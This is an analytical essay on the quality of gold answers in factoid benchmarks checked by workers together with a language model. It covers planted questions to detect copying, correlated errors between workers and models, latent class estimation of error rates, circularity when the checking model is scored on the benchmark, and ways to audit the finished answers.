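With 20 planted questions, a worker who copies 30% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of escaping notice, but one who copies 5% of the time has a 36% chance. With 100 questions, the second worker's chance falls to 0.6%. Giving 100 planted questions to each of ten workers costs $200 at MoNaCo's rate. The test is weaker if the worker uses a different chatbot, because it may answer the planted questions correctly. The test also can't expose an error in a source that both the worker and the people who verified the planted answers relied on.

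Telling workers the correct answer after a planted question may make them more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback, but only 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Workers who get feedback on only one question in ten would presumably learn more slowly. Feedback also reveals which questions were planted, so the builder can't reuse them with workers who might talk to each other.

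Only a second source can reveal errors in Wikipedia itself. SimpleQA's rule about two websites is an example, but a second website helps only if it didn't copy the first. For a film's release date, a newspaper review from the time is better than another online encyclopedia. Finding such a source for every question would cancel much of the hybrid check's savings. A cheaper rule is to send the second worker on a disputed question to a source other than Wikipedia. This needs no additional look-ups, although each may take longer, and it prevents two readers of the same mistaken page from outvoting a model that was right. The rule doesn't help when the model repeats the page's mistake, because then there is no dispute. To find those errors, the builder has to check some of the agreed answers against other sources, starting with exact dates and numbers.

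## Estimating how many wrong answers get through

Honest workers who never open a chatbot still make mistakes, and sometimes the checking model makes the same ones. How many wrong gold answers this leaves depends on four quantities:

- *w* is the worker's error rate, the share of questions the worker gets wrong.
- *m* is the checking model's error rate.
- *b* is the share of questions that both get wrong.
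- *c* is the chance that the two answers are the same when both are wrong.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is always 1. On a question about a name or a date, two wrong answers can easily differ, so *c* is lower.

### The error rate among matches

Suppose the matcher never makes a mistake (false matches would increase all the figures below). The check then accepts an answer in the first round in two situations.

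In the first, the worker and the model are both right. This happens on a fraction 1 − *w* − *m* + *b* of the questions. Both *w* and *m* include the questions that the worker and the model both get wrong, so subtracting them removes those questions twice, and adding *b* restores them once.

In the second, both are wrong in the same way. This shared error happens on a fraction *bc* of the questions.

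The error rate among first-round matches is the second share divided by the sum of the two:

*bc* / (1 − *w* − *m* + *b* + *bc*).

The numerator excludes the worker's other mistakes. If the model is right, or wrong in a different way, its answer differs from the worker's and the question goes to a second worker.

### Three illustrative cases

Wolfson and colleagues don't report any of the four quantities for MoNaCo, so the numbers here are made up to illustrate the formula. In each case, the worker gets 8% of the questions wrong and the model 15%. If their errors are independent, the model also gets 15% of the questions the worker missed wrong, so *b* is 8% × 15% = 1.2%.

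| Case | *b* | *c* | Disputed questions | Wrong answers among matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, open questions | 1.2% | 0.2 | 21.6% | 0.3% |
| Independent errors, yes-or-no questions | 1.2% | 1 | 20.6% | 1.5% |
| Dependent errors, open questions | 5% | 0.6 | 15.0% | 3.5% |

If the worker and the model make errors independently, they are both right on 782 out of 1,000 open questions and both wrong on 12. They give the same wrong answer on two or three of those 12, and these get through. If the questions were yes-or-no, all 12 would get through, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

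In the third case, the worker and the model tend to fail on the same questions, for example because they rely on the same mistaken page. *c* would be 0.6 if half of their joint mistakes came from a common source and always coincided, while the other half coincided one time in five. The check then accepts 850 of 1,000 answers, 30 of which are wrong.

The model's average accuracy matters much less than this overlap. If its error rate doubles to 30% but its errors stay independent of the worker's, only 0.7% of the matches on open questions are wrong. If its error rate falls to 8% but the overlap stays the same as in the third case, 3.3% are wrong. The weaker model is the safer checker, but it costs more to use because 35% of the questions go to a second worker, compared with 8% for the better model.

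A low dispute rate therefore doesn't show that the gold answers are good. The third case has the fewest disputes in the table and the most errors. Its 15% dispute rate could also come from a worker who is wrong 5% of the time and a model that is wrong 10.6% of the time, with independent errors and *c* = 0.2. Only about 0.1% of the matches would then be wrong.

### How much errors overlap in practice

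The closest measurements compare models with other models, or with students taking multiple-choice tests.

Models share errors far more often than chance would explain. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares how several models classify the same documents. On one dataset, pairs of models shared an average of 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. If the two models in a pair are equally accurate, *b* is about three times what it would be if their errors were independent. In the third case above, the ratio is about four.

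Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the counterpart of *c* for pairs of language models. When two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If a benchmark builder adds a second checking model, its agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

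A tempting wrong answer is enough to explain some of this overlap. Many people and models that don't know the capital of Australia will choose Sydney. Tieman and Markou (2026) allow for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They use the wrong answers that other models gave to a question to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer to it. After this adjustment, they found that models whose writing had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest.

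*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) provides the best evidence for people and models together. The study used 3,202 four-choice questions with records of how students had answered. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong option roughly half the time, and up to 59% of the time for larger models. The value of *c* is lower than these rates because students spread their mistakes over all three wrong options. If 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose those options, as in an example from the paper, a wrong model with typical preferences would match a randomly chosen mistaken student about 38% of the time, not far above the one in three expected by chance.

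Accidental matches are rarer on factoid questions than in these tests, because workers don't get a short list of wrong answers to choose from. But workers look up the answers to factoid questions, which adds another source of matches, since a worker and a model that take a wrong date from the same page will always match. The true value of *c* probably depends more on how many mistakes come from sources than on similarities in how people and models reach answers.

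### What happens to disputed questions

The formula covers only the first round. Disputed questions can also end with a wrong gold answer. How often they do depends on whether the model's answer still counts once a second worker has replied, which the MoNaCo paper doesn't specify.

The effect is easiest to follow on yes-or-no questions. If workers are again wrong 8% of the time and the model 15%, and all errors are independent, a worker and the model agree on the wrong answer for 1.2% of questions and disagree on 20.6%.

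If the model keeps its vote, the second worker must agree with either the first worker or the model, and so decides every dispute. The second worker is wrong 8% of the time. Disputes therefore add 8% of 20.6%, or about 1.6%, to the 1.2% from the first round, so 2.8% of all gold answers end up wrong. A majority vote among two workers and the model gives the same result. More than half of the wrong answers come from disputed questions, which a builder might have trusted most because two people had checked them.

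If only the workers' answers count after a dispute, 2.3% of the gold answers end up wrong. A majority vote among three workers, with no model, leaves 1.8% wrong. The third worker has to answer only when the first two disagree.

| Rule | Wrong gold answers | Look-ups per question |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, no check | 8.0% | 1.00 |
| Model keeps its vote | 2.8% | 1.21 |
| Only workers count after a dispute | 2.3% | 1.28 |
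| Up to three workers, no model | 1.8% | 2.15 |

MoNaCo has 40,125 yes-or-no questions. At $0.20 per look-up, taking away the model's vote would cost about $590 and remove about 200 wrong answers, or roughly $3 each. Replacing the model with people throughout would cost another $7,000 and remove about 200 more, at $34 each. On these assumptions, the workers-only rule is clearly worth the cost. Full human checking is worthwhile only if the benchmark must have very few wrong answers.

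The workers-only rule leaves fewer errors here because the model is less accurate than a worker. If the two were equally accurate, both rules would leave the same number of errors. With a model that is wrong 4% of the time, keeping its vote leaves 1.2% of the answers wrong, compared with 1.5% under the workers-only rule. A builder who has measured both error rates in a pilot can choose the rule separately for each type of question. Another reason to be wary of the model's vote is that, whenever it decides a dispute, the gold answer shifts towards the output of a model that may later be tested on the benchmark.

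Far fewer wrong answers get through on open questions. If any two wrong answers coincide one time in five, about 0.7% of the gold answers end up wrong even when the model keeps its vote, because a mistaken second worker seldom gives the same wrong name as anyone else. Neither rule catches many dependent errors. In the third case above, 3% of all questions have a wrong gold answer before any dispute goes to a second worker.

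### Small error rates in long questions

A benchmark that scores each factoid question separately can tolerate an error rate of 1%. It matters more when the answers feed into a larger question. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong and the errors fall at random, the chance that all *n* answers behind a long question are right is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The median long question in MoNaCo depends on 23 smaller ones. If 1% of such answers are wrong, all 23 are right only 79% of the time.

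| Wrong answers | All right, 23 questions | All right, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93% | 74% |
| 1% | 79% | 37% |
| 2.8% | 52% | 6% |
| 3.5% | 44% | 3% |

The table treats each smaller question as having one answer, but some of MoNaCo's have a list of answers. If every list item counts separately, the median rises from 23 to 53 answers. If 1% of answers are wrong, all 53 are right 59% of the time. The errors may bunch together, for example when one careless worker answers everything about a single country. Then more of the long questions have no errors, but the ones with errors have several.

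Some errors don't change the final answer. For example, one of MoNaCo's questions asks which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients. A wrong birthplace for one laureate can change the answer only if the two lowest categories are nearly tied.

A single wrong figure is more likely to change the answer when the question is about a maximum. Another question is about the highest percentage of parliament seats that monarchist parties held during the French Third Republic. If one election's figure is wrongly recorded as 90% instead of 9%, 90% will probably become the answer, however accurate the other figures are.

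Mistakes in early steps can also spread to the questions generated from them. If a worker names the wrong party leader, the next worker is asked for the gender of the wrong person. That worker and GPT-4o may both answer correctly, and the check then confirms an answer that doesn't belong in the calculation.

Wolfson and colleagues validated the final answers by hand, which should have caught errors such as a false monarchist majority. A builder who plans to publish the smaller questions as a separate benchmark can't rely on that validation, because it can miss wrong answers that don't change the final result. Models would then be scored against those wrong answers.

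### Estimating errors without known answers

Reviewing the disputes from a hybrid check doesn't show how many wrong answers remain, because the check lets through errors on which the model and the annotators agree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 items on which models and human annotators had disagreed, and found that many of the disagreements came from annotators' mistakes. Correcting those mistakes would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the paper calls that conclusion premature because the annotators might also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

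Statisticians have more ambitious methods, which estimate how often each annotator is wrong from the pattern of agreement alone. The best known comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who developed it for patient records. It needs several annotators who label the same items, and can start from a rough guess such as the majority answer for each item. It then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out for language models:

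1. Using the current estimates of the annotators' error rates, calculate how likely each possible answer is to be the true one.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with those probabilities and update the error rates.

As in AQER, the steps repeat until the numbers settle, and annotators who often disagree with the others count for less.

The first step multiplies the evidence from different annotators. Suppose that a worker who is right 92% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time both answer "no", and that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The worker's answer favours "no" by 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1, and the model's by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of about 65 to 1, so the chance that "no" is wrong is 1.5%. As in the second case above, which gave the same figure, this is correct because the errors are independent once the true answer is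 given. If the model tends to make the same errors as the worker, its "no" adds much less evidence, and multiplying counts the same evidence twice.

The hybrid check usually has only two answers per question, which is too few for this method. The method has to estimate five unknowns: the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and two error rates each for the worker and the model, one for questions whose true answer is "yes" and one for those whose true answer is "no". Two yes-or-no answers have four possible combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers.

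Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way around this for medical tests. They apply the same two tests to two populations with different rates of the disease, and assume that each test's error rates are the same in both. The second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, so the equations can be solved, with six numbers for six unknowns. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. The method estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, while an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found 3.0% and 3.3%.

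A benchmark builder could try the same with two groups of yes-or-no questions, one with few "yes" answers and one with many. But Hui and Walter also assume that the two tests' errors are independent given the truth, which they consider reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less reasonable for a worker reading Wikipedia and a model trained on it, because both rely on the same source.

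### Why shared errors defeat these methods

When the worker and the model give the same wrong answer, the records look the same as if both were right. A method that assumes their errors are independent treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates how accurate both are.

Suppose that the true answer is "yes" for 20% of the questions in one group and 70% in the other. The worker is wrong 8% of the time, the model 15%, and both together 5%, whatever the true answer. Solving Hui and Walter's equations for these numbers gives the following:

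| | True value | Hui and Walter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's error rate | 8% | 2.9% |
| Model's error rate | 15% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong answers among matches | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The estimates reproduce the observed answers perfectly, so the builder could not tell from the data that the last figure is too low by a factor of about 16.

Real data show the same bias. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains why methods of this kind tend to make annotators look too accurate, and collects cases where the truth was known. In one, researchers gave three hearing tests to 666 people. For the first test, the method estimated that 12.9% of people without an impairment would test positive, but the true figure was 40.1%.

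In another study, graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. University records showed that 26.2% of those who had a D or an F denied it on the first question, while the method estimated 2.1%. Presumably, many people who had forgotten or hidden a bad grade denied it under more than one wording, so the method treated their consistent answers as true.

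The usual ways of checking for dependent errors beforehand are poor. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests, two of which had dependent errors. Standard diagnostics picked out the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests in at least half of the cases. The method also tended to overrate the dependent tests and underrate the others. In a benchmark, a careful worker who looks things up in old newspapers could therefore be rated below colleagues and a model that all repeat Wikipedia.

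Newer methods allow for dependence between tests, but in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) got reasonably reliable results mainly when they specified which tests depended on each other. A benchmark builder can guess that the worker's and the model's answers are dependent, but with only those two answers, the data can't show how strongly.

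Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators where a method that assumes independence assigns the wrong label a probability near 1, even though it uses each annotator's exact accuracy. More generally, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels, if models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their answers alone are compatible with any share of items having "yes" as the correct answer, from none to all. Repeating the question or asking more models doesn't narrow that range without outside information, such as the models' accuracy on items with known answers.

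The pilot can supply that information if an ordinary worker also answers the sample, because the builder can then count how often the worker and the model gave the same wrong answer. With independent errors on open questions, a pilot of 500 should contain about one such case. In the dependent case it should contain about 15, and the true share would then probably lie between 1.8% and 4.9%. That is precise enough to tell the two situations apart, unless the people who verified the pilot's answers took them from the same page that misled the worker and the model.

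## Scoring a model on answers it helped to check

A hybrid check misses some wrong gold answers because the checking model gave the same answers. If the builder then tests that model on the benchmark, the model gets credit for those mistakes, and its score is too high relative to other models' scores. This distortion, called circularity, also raises the scores of other models that tend to make the same mistakes.

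### Where the extra points come from

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a*. On a share *g* of the questions, the gold answer is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, so it gains a point. On a share *l*, the gold answer is wrong and the model is right, so it loses one. Its measured score is

*a* + *g* − *l*.

For an accurate model that had no part in the check, *l* is much larger than *g*, and the score falls. For the model that helped with the check, *g* can be larger than *l*.

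The yes-or-no example from the last section shows this. Workers are wrong 8% of the time and the checking model 15%, their errors are independent, and the model keeps its vote, so the second worker decides every dispute. The example also assumes that the model gives the same answers in the test as it gave in the check. Wrong gold answers then arise in three ways:

| What happened | Questions per 1,000 | Effect on the checking model's score |
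|---|---|---|
| First worker and model both wrong | 12.0 | Gains a point |
| Model wrong, first worker right, second worker wrong | 11.0 | Gains a point |
| Model right, both workers wrong | 5.4 | Loses a point |

The checking model gains 2.3 percentage points and loses 0.5, so its true 85% becomes a measured 86.8%. A rival that never makes a mistake is marked wrong on all 28 or so of these questions and scores 97.2%. The measured gap between them is 10.4 percentage points, while the true gap is 15. The difference of about 4.6 points comes entirely from the 23 questions that the checking model got wrong, because it is marked right on them and the rival is marked wrong. On the questions that the checking model got right, both are marked wrong, so the gap doesn't change.

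Few real models are perfect, so comparing the checking model with an equally accurate one is more useful. A model that is also 85% accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the checking model's, would score 83.0%, which is 3.8 points lower than the checking model. It would need a true accuracy of 89% to match the checking model's score. A model with unrelated errors and a true accuracy between 85% and 89% would rank below the checking model despite being more accurate.

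| How disputes are settled | Checking model (true 85%) | Unrelated model (true 85%) | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its vote | 86.8% | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Only workers count after a dispute | 85.2% | 83.4% | 97.7% |
| Up to three workers, no model | 83.7% | 83.7% | 98.2% |

Taking away the model's vote halves its unfair lead. The rest of the lead comes from shared errors, which never reach a second worker.

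On open questions, the effect is smaller if errors are independent. When two wrong answers coincide one time in five, the checking model scores 85.4% and the perfect rival 99.3%, so the gap shrinks by only about one point. Dependent errors shrink it much more. In the earlier case where a common source misled both the worker and the model, shared errors on 3% of all questions add three points to the checking model's score and take three from the perfect rival's, so the gap shrinks by at least six.

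### Dropping the disputed questions

Some builders may drop disputed questions instead of paying for a second worker. Every remaining gold answer then matches the checking model's answer, so that model scores 100% whatever its true accuracy.

In the example, 794 of 1,000 questions remain, and 12 of them have a wrong gold answer. The perfect model scores 98.5% and ranks below the checking model. The unrelated model with 85% accuracy scores 83.9%.

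Correcting the gold answers afterwards barely helps. The checking model was wrong on 150 of the original 1,000 questions. Dropping the disputed questions removes 138 of these from the test, and the model's wrong answers to the other 12 are marked correct. If the builder later found and fixed all 12, the model would still score 98.5%, because most of the questions it got wrong are gone. This problem would remain even if the workers never made a mistake. MultiLoKo also discards disputed questions, but its disputes are between people, so no tested model affects which questions stay.

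### Models that make the same mistakes

A benchmark builder can avoid the worst of this problem by never testing the model that helped check the answers. The problem remains for models that resemble it, and it is hard to judge from the outside which ones do.

The largest study of the question is the work on correlated errors by Kim and colleagues, who used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on HuggingFace and 71 models answering 14,042 on Helm. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings. Models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong option, and the researchers estimated how much various traits of a pair add to that agreement:

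| Trait of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, choosing a checking model from another company would reduce agreement on wrong answers by about two points, but choosing a very accurate one could raise it by far more. Some of the pairs that agreed most often had no announced link. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

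Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others, without workers. This overrated models that were less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially models from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

More recent models' errors seem to overlap at least as much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would, which means any two of them shared roughly 60% of their mistakes. Across six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini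 models.

If another model overlapped that much with the checking model on the yes-or-no questions in the example, it would get much of the checking model's advantage. A model that had a true accuracy of 85% and made 60% of the checking model's mistakes would score 85.0%, two points more than an equally accurate model with unrelated errors. Picking the better of two responses is a different task from recalling a fact, so the overlap on factoid questions could be higher or lower.

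Some of these shared mistakes may come from flaws in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Studies that rely on an imperfect key will therefore overstate how much good models' errors overlap. However, Bradley also found that most keyed answers were right and that all 37 models still shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

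Adding checking models from several companies gives limited protection, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that leading models all fail on the same question far more often than the correlations between pairs would predict, even with only one model from each company.

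A more promising choice is a checking model that is quite unlike the models under test. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This is partly because models with very different error rates can't have highly correlated errors, but 0.07 is still low. A small checking model would be wrong more often and send more questions to a second worker. For a builder who mainly wants to compare leading models, the extra cost is probably worth it, as long as the benchmark doesn't also rank models related to the checking model.

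### Measured effects of a model's own labels

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing circularity directly. It replaced the human labels on human-written questions with a model's own, then compared that model's score with the average score of a group of models. Across seven models, including GPT-4o, this raised the labelling model's relative score by 0.092 on mathematics and 0.055 on language understanding. A model that matched the average would therefore have appeared about 9% better than average in mathematics.

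No worker checked those labels, so a hybrid check should produce a smaller bias. In the experiment, when the models wrote the questions as well as the labels, wrong labels accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the models' choice of topics and their writing style, neither of which applies when people write the questions.

Yuan and colleagues also let each model see the other models' answers before it settled on a label. This lowered the total bias only from 0.121 to 0.111 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.058 in language understanding. Combining benchmarks made by several models reduced the bias in mathematics much more, from 0.100 (the level after the smaller fixes) to 0.022.

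A builder could use this idea by dividing the questions at random among checking models from different companies. With four models, each would check a quarter of the questions, and its lead in the yes-or-no example would fall from 3.8 points to about one. Mistakes that all four models make would stay in the benchmark.

Models may also favor answers from their own model family, which matters when a model serves as matcher or later grades the test. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of responses, with no model judging its own. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Alibaba's Qwen look heavily biased and 01.AI's Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote better responses and Yi wrote worse ones. To correct for this, the researchers compared how different judges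 treated the same family's responses. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family by about three to four points, while a Qwen judge was nearly three points harsher on its own. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. All three studies involve longer texts, and Awuni and colleagues link much of the preference to how predictable the wording is to the judge. Names and dates allow little variation in wording, so the repeated wrong answers are the greater worry on factoid questions.

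### The argument that errors affect every model equally

Benchmark builders sometimes accept that their reference answers contain errors but say that the ranking of models is still reliable. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* for a set of 57,750 engineering questions whose reference answers OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote. They say that errors in those answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings".

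This is correct for errors that are unrelated to the models' answers. On yes-or-no questions, random errors at a rate *e* multiply the expected gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*. With 2.8% of gold answers wrong, a gap of 15 points shrinks to about 14, and the better model stays ahead. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can judge how efficiently programs run, notes that a wrong label is wrong for every model at once, so it mostly cancels when two models are compared. Treating the errors as separate for each model overstates the uncertainty about the gap by a factor of two to three. The argument works there because a measuring program supplied the labels, and none of the tested models did.

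The equal-effect argument fails when the wrong gold answers came from a tested model or a close relative. In the yes-or-no example, the error rate is still 2.8%, but the gap shrinks by 4.6 points instead of 0.9, and the order reverses for any unrelated rival between 85% and 89%. ERI is exposed to this problem because GPT-5, its top scorer, comes from the same company and generation as the model that wrote the reference answers. GPT-5 scored 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. It may well have deserved first place, but the equal-effect argument can't show that.

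Naser and colleagues offer three further arguments. They say that the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline, but this is hard to accept because GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and one of the three judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, all come from OpenAI. They also argue that a wrong reference answer would have made at least one strong model disagree, whereas GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. Finally, they take 1.7%, the share of questions on which these models scored 3 or less, as an upper limit on the share of invented reference answers. The last two arguments assume that strong models don't repeat one another's mistakes. If all three repeat an error in the reference answer, they score well and the question looks sound. The most reassuring evidence is about the grading, where the models' ranking stayed the same with each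 of the three judges.

Simulations with random errors also miss systematic bias. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped grades at random in 1,000 runs and found that rankings hardly changed, but it notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

Real corrections also suggest that rankings change less than scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in image-recognition benchmarks. Accepting additional correct labels raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a stricter correction of one half of the benchmark, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. None of the tested models checked those labels, so the result is weak evidence about circularity. A move of two places can also matter a great deal to a developer who wants to announce the best model.

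### What RPC-Bench does about it

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses circularity more openly than most benchmark papers. The benchmark tests whether models understand research papers, using questions drawn from exchanges between reviewers and authors. GPT-4o split the exchanges into single points, and GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote those points as questions and answers.

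The researchers took several precautions. The models could rephrase what the papers' authors had written but were not supposed to add information. For the validation and test sets, annotators saw the two rewritten versions in random order without the models' names and chose the better one, or wrote their own if neither was good enough. Other annotators reviewed the result. To grade the models under test, the researchers picked the two judges that agreed most closely with people and averaged their scores.

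These precautions are sensible, but they probably matter more for facts than for wording, because the substance of each answer comes from a paper's authors. People supplied 65.5% of the final answers, DeepSeek 22.5% and GLM 12.0%, so the wording of about a third still comes from two model families that the benchmark also ranks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.9 on a combined measure of correctness and completeness, less than a point ahead of Qwen3. A slight advantage from familiar phrasing could explain that lead, though there is no evidence that it does.

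The grading may have a similar problem. The two judges that agreed best with people were GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and the benchmark ranks GPT-5 first and Gemini 2.5 second. A judge can agree well with people on average and still slightly favor its own answers. Chen and colleagues could test for both problems with data they already have. They could compare the rankings on answers written by people with the rankings on answers written by DeepSeek or GLM, and they could have a judge from a model family the benchmark doesn't test regrade a sample.

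### How exposed MoNaCo is

Wolfson and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MoNaCo, whose answers it had helped to check. It scored an F1 of 49.0, compared with 61.2 for OpenAI's o3. The lower score doesn't rule out that GPT-4o benefited substantially from its role in the checking.

A low score doesn't show that a model gained nothing from helping to check the answers. Circularity raises a model's score above what it would have been with correct gold answers, and this can happen whether the score is high or low. In the yes-or-no example, the checking model gains 1.8 points and still finishes more than ten points behind the perfect rival. GPT-4o did badly on MoNaCo mainly because the long questions require it to recall and combine dozens of facts, and a few undeserved points wouldn't be noticeable in a total of 49.0. Comparing it with o3 doesn't help much, because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may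 share some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for circularity to plausibly explain their order. GPT-4o's rank among models with closer scores is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.5, o3-mini 48.8 and Llama 3.1 405B 47.7. When Wolfson and colleagues gave the models examples with full chains of reasoning, GPT-4o scored 55.05 and DeepSeek-V3 55.04. A half-point advantage from circularity would change some of these rankings.

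The advantage is probably small. The benchmark scores only the final answers, and the hand validation had a fair chance of catching any error that visibly changed a final answer. GPT-4o also did not help check the list questions, on which many of the smaller questions depend.

To benefit from a mistake in the benchmark answer, GPT-4o would also have to do more than repeat it. In the test, it gets only the long question and has to work out the rest itself. Suppose one of 23 smaller answers is wrong because GPT-4o made the same mistake as the worker. To reach the same wrong total, GPT-4o would normally have to repeat that mistake and get the other 22 answers right. If it had an independent 90% chance of getting each of those right, it would get all 22 right only about 10% of the time.

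Long questions whose final answer is a list are more exposed to this problem. One asks which of Gabriel García Márquez's books draw on real historical events, which requires a yes-or-no answer for each book. If GPT-4o and a worker both wrongly said yes for one novel, that novel would join the gold list, and GPT-4o could earn credit for naming it, regardless of its answers for the other books. The hand validation is the main protection, and it should work fairly well because a short list of books is easier to check than a percentage calculated from hundreds of answers.

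The protection disappears if someone uses MoNaCo's smaller questions as a separate benchmark. At the error rates in the example, GPT-4o would get credit for about 920 wrong answers on the 40,125 yes-or-no questions alone.

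## Auditing the finished answers and correcting the scores

A pilot estimates how often the worker and the checking model will make the same mistake. Once the benchmark is complete, the builder can use two audits to measure how many wrong gold answers it contains. In a targeted review, people recheck the questions on which strong models contradict the gold answer. In a random audit, they recheck randomly chosen questions, including those on which everyone agreed. The targeted review finds far more errors per hour, but it misses any wrong answer that all the models repeat, and it doesn't give an error rate for the benchmark.

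### Reviewing answers that strong models contradict

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 yes-or-no questions and 140 of the gold answers (2.8%) are wrong. A strong model with search is right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the benchmark's. It will contradict about 137 of the wrong gold answers and 97 of the correct ones. Reviewers will find wrong gold answers in more than half of these 234 questions, compared with six or seven in 234 questions picked at random.

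The review is much less effective if the model makes the same mistakes as the benchmark. If the model repeats half of the wrong gold answers, perhaps because it reads the same web pages the workers did, the review misses about 70 errors.

The original checking model is a poor choice for auditing the finished answers, because it will mostly repeat the answers it gave during the check. Newer models from other developers are better, and using several is fairer. If people review only the questions that one model appears to get wrong, their corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it, because nobody reviews the questions on which it matched a wrong gold answer.

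Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampling the larger ones. They gave every question to several leading models and read each question that at least one model got wrong. The questions in the three reading comprehension benchmarks are the closest to factoid questions, because most have short answers. Of 750 such questions, the researchers removed 193 as badly posed and corrected the answers to 16, so the question was at fault about 12 times as often as the answer alone. They call their counts a lower bound because the review would miss a faulty gold answer that all the models happened to agree with.

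*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of many models to find suspicious questions. If models that do well on the rest of a benchmark tend to get one question wrong, its gold answer may be at fault. Reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case 84% had a real flaw. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models, which a new benchmark rarely has.

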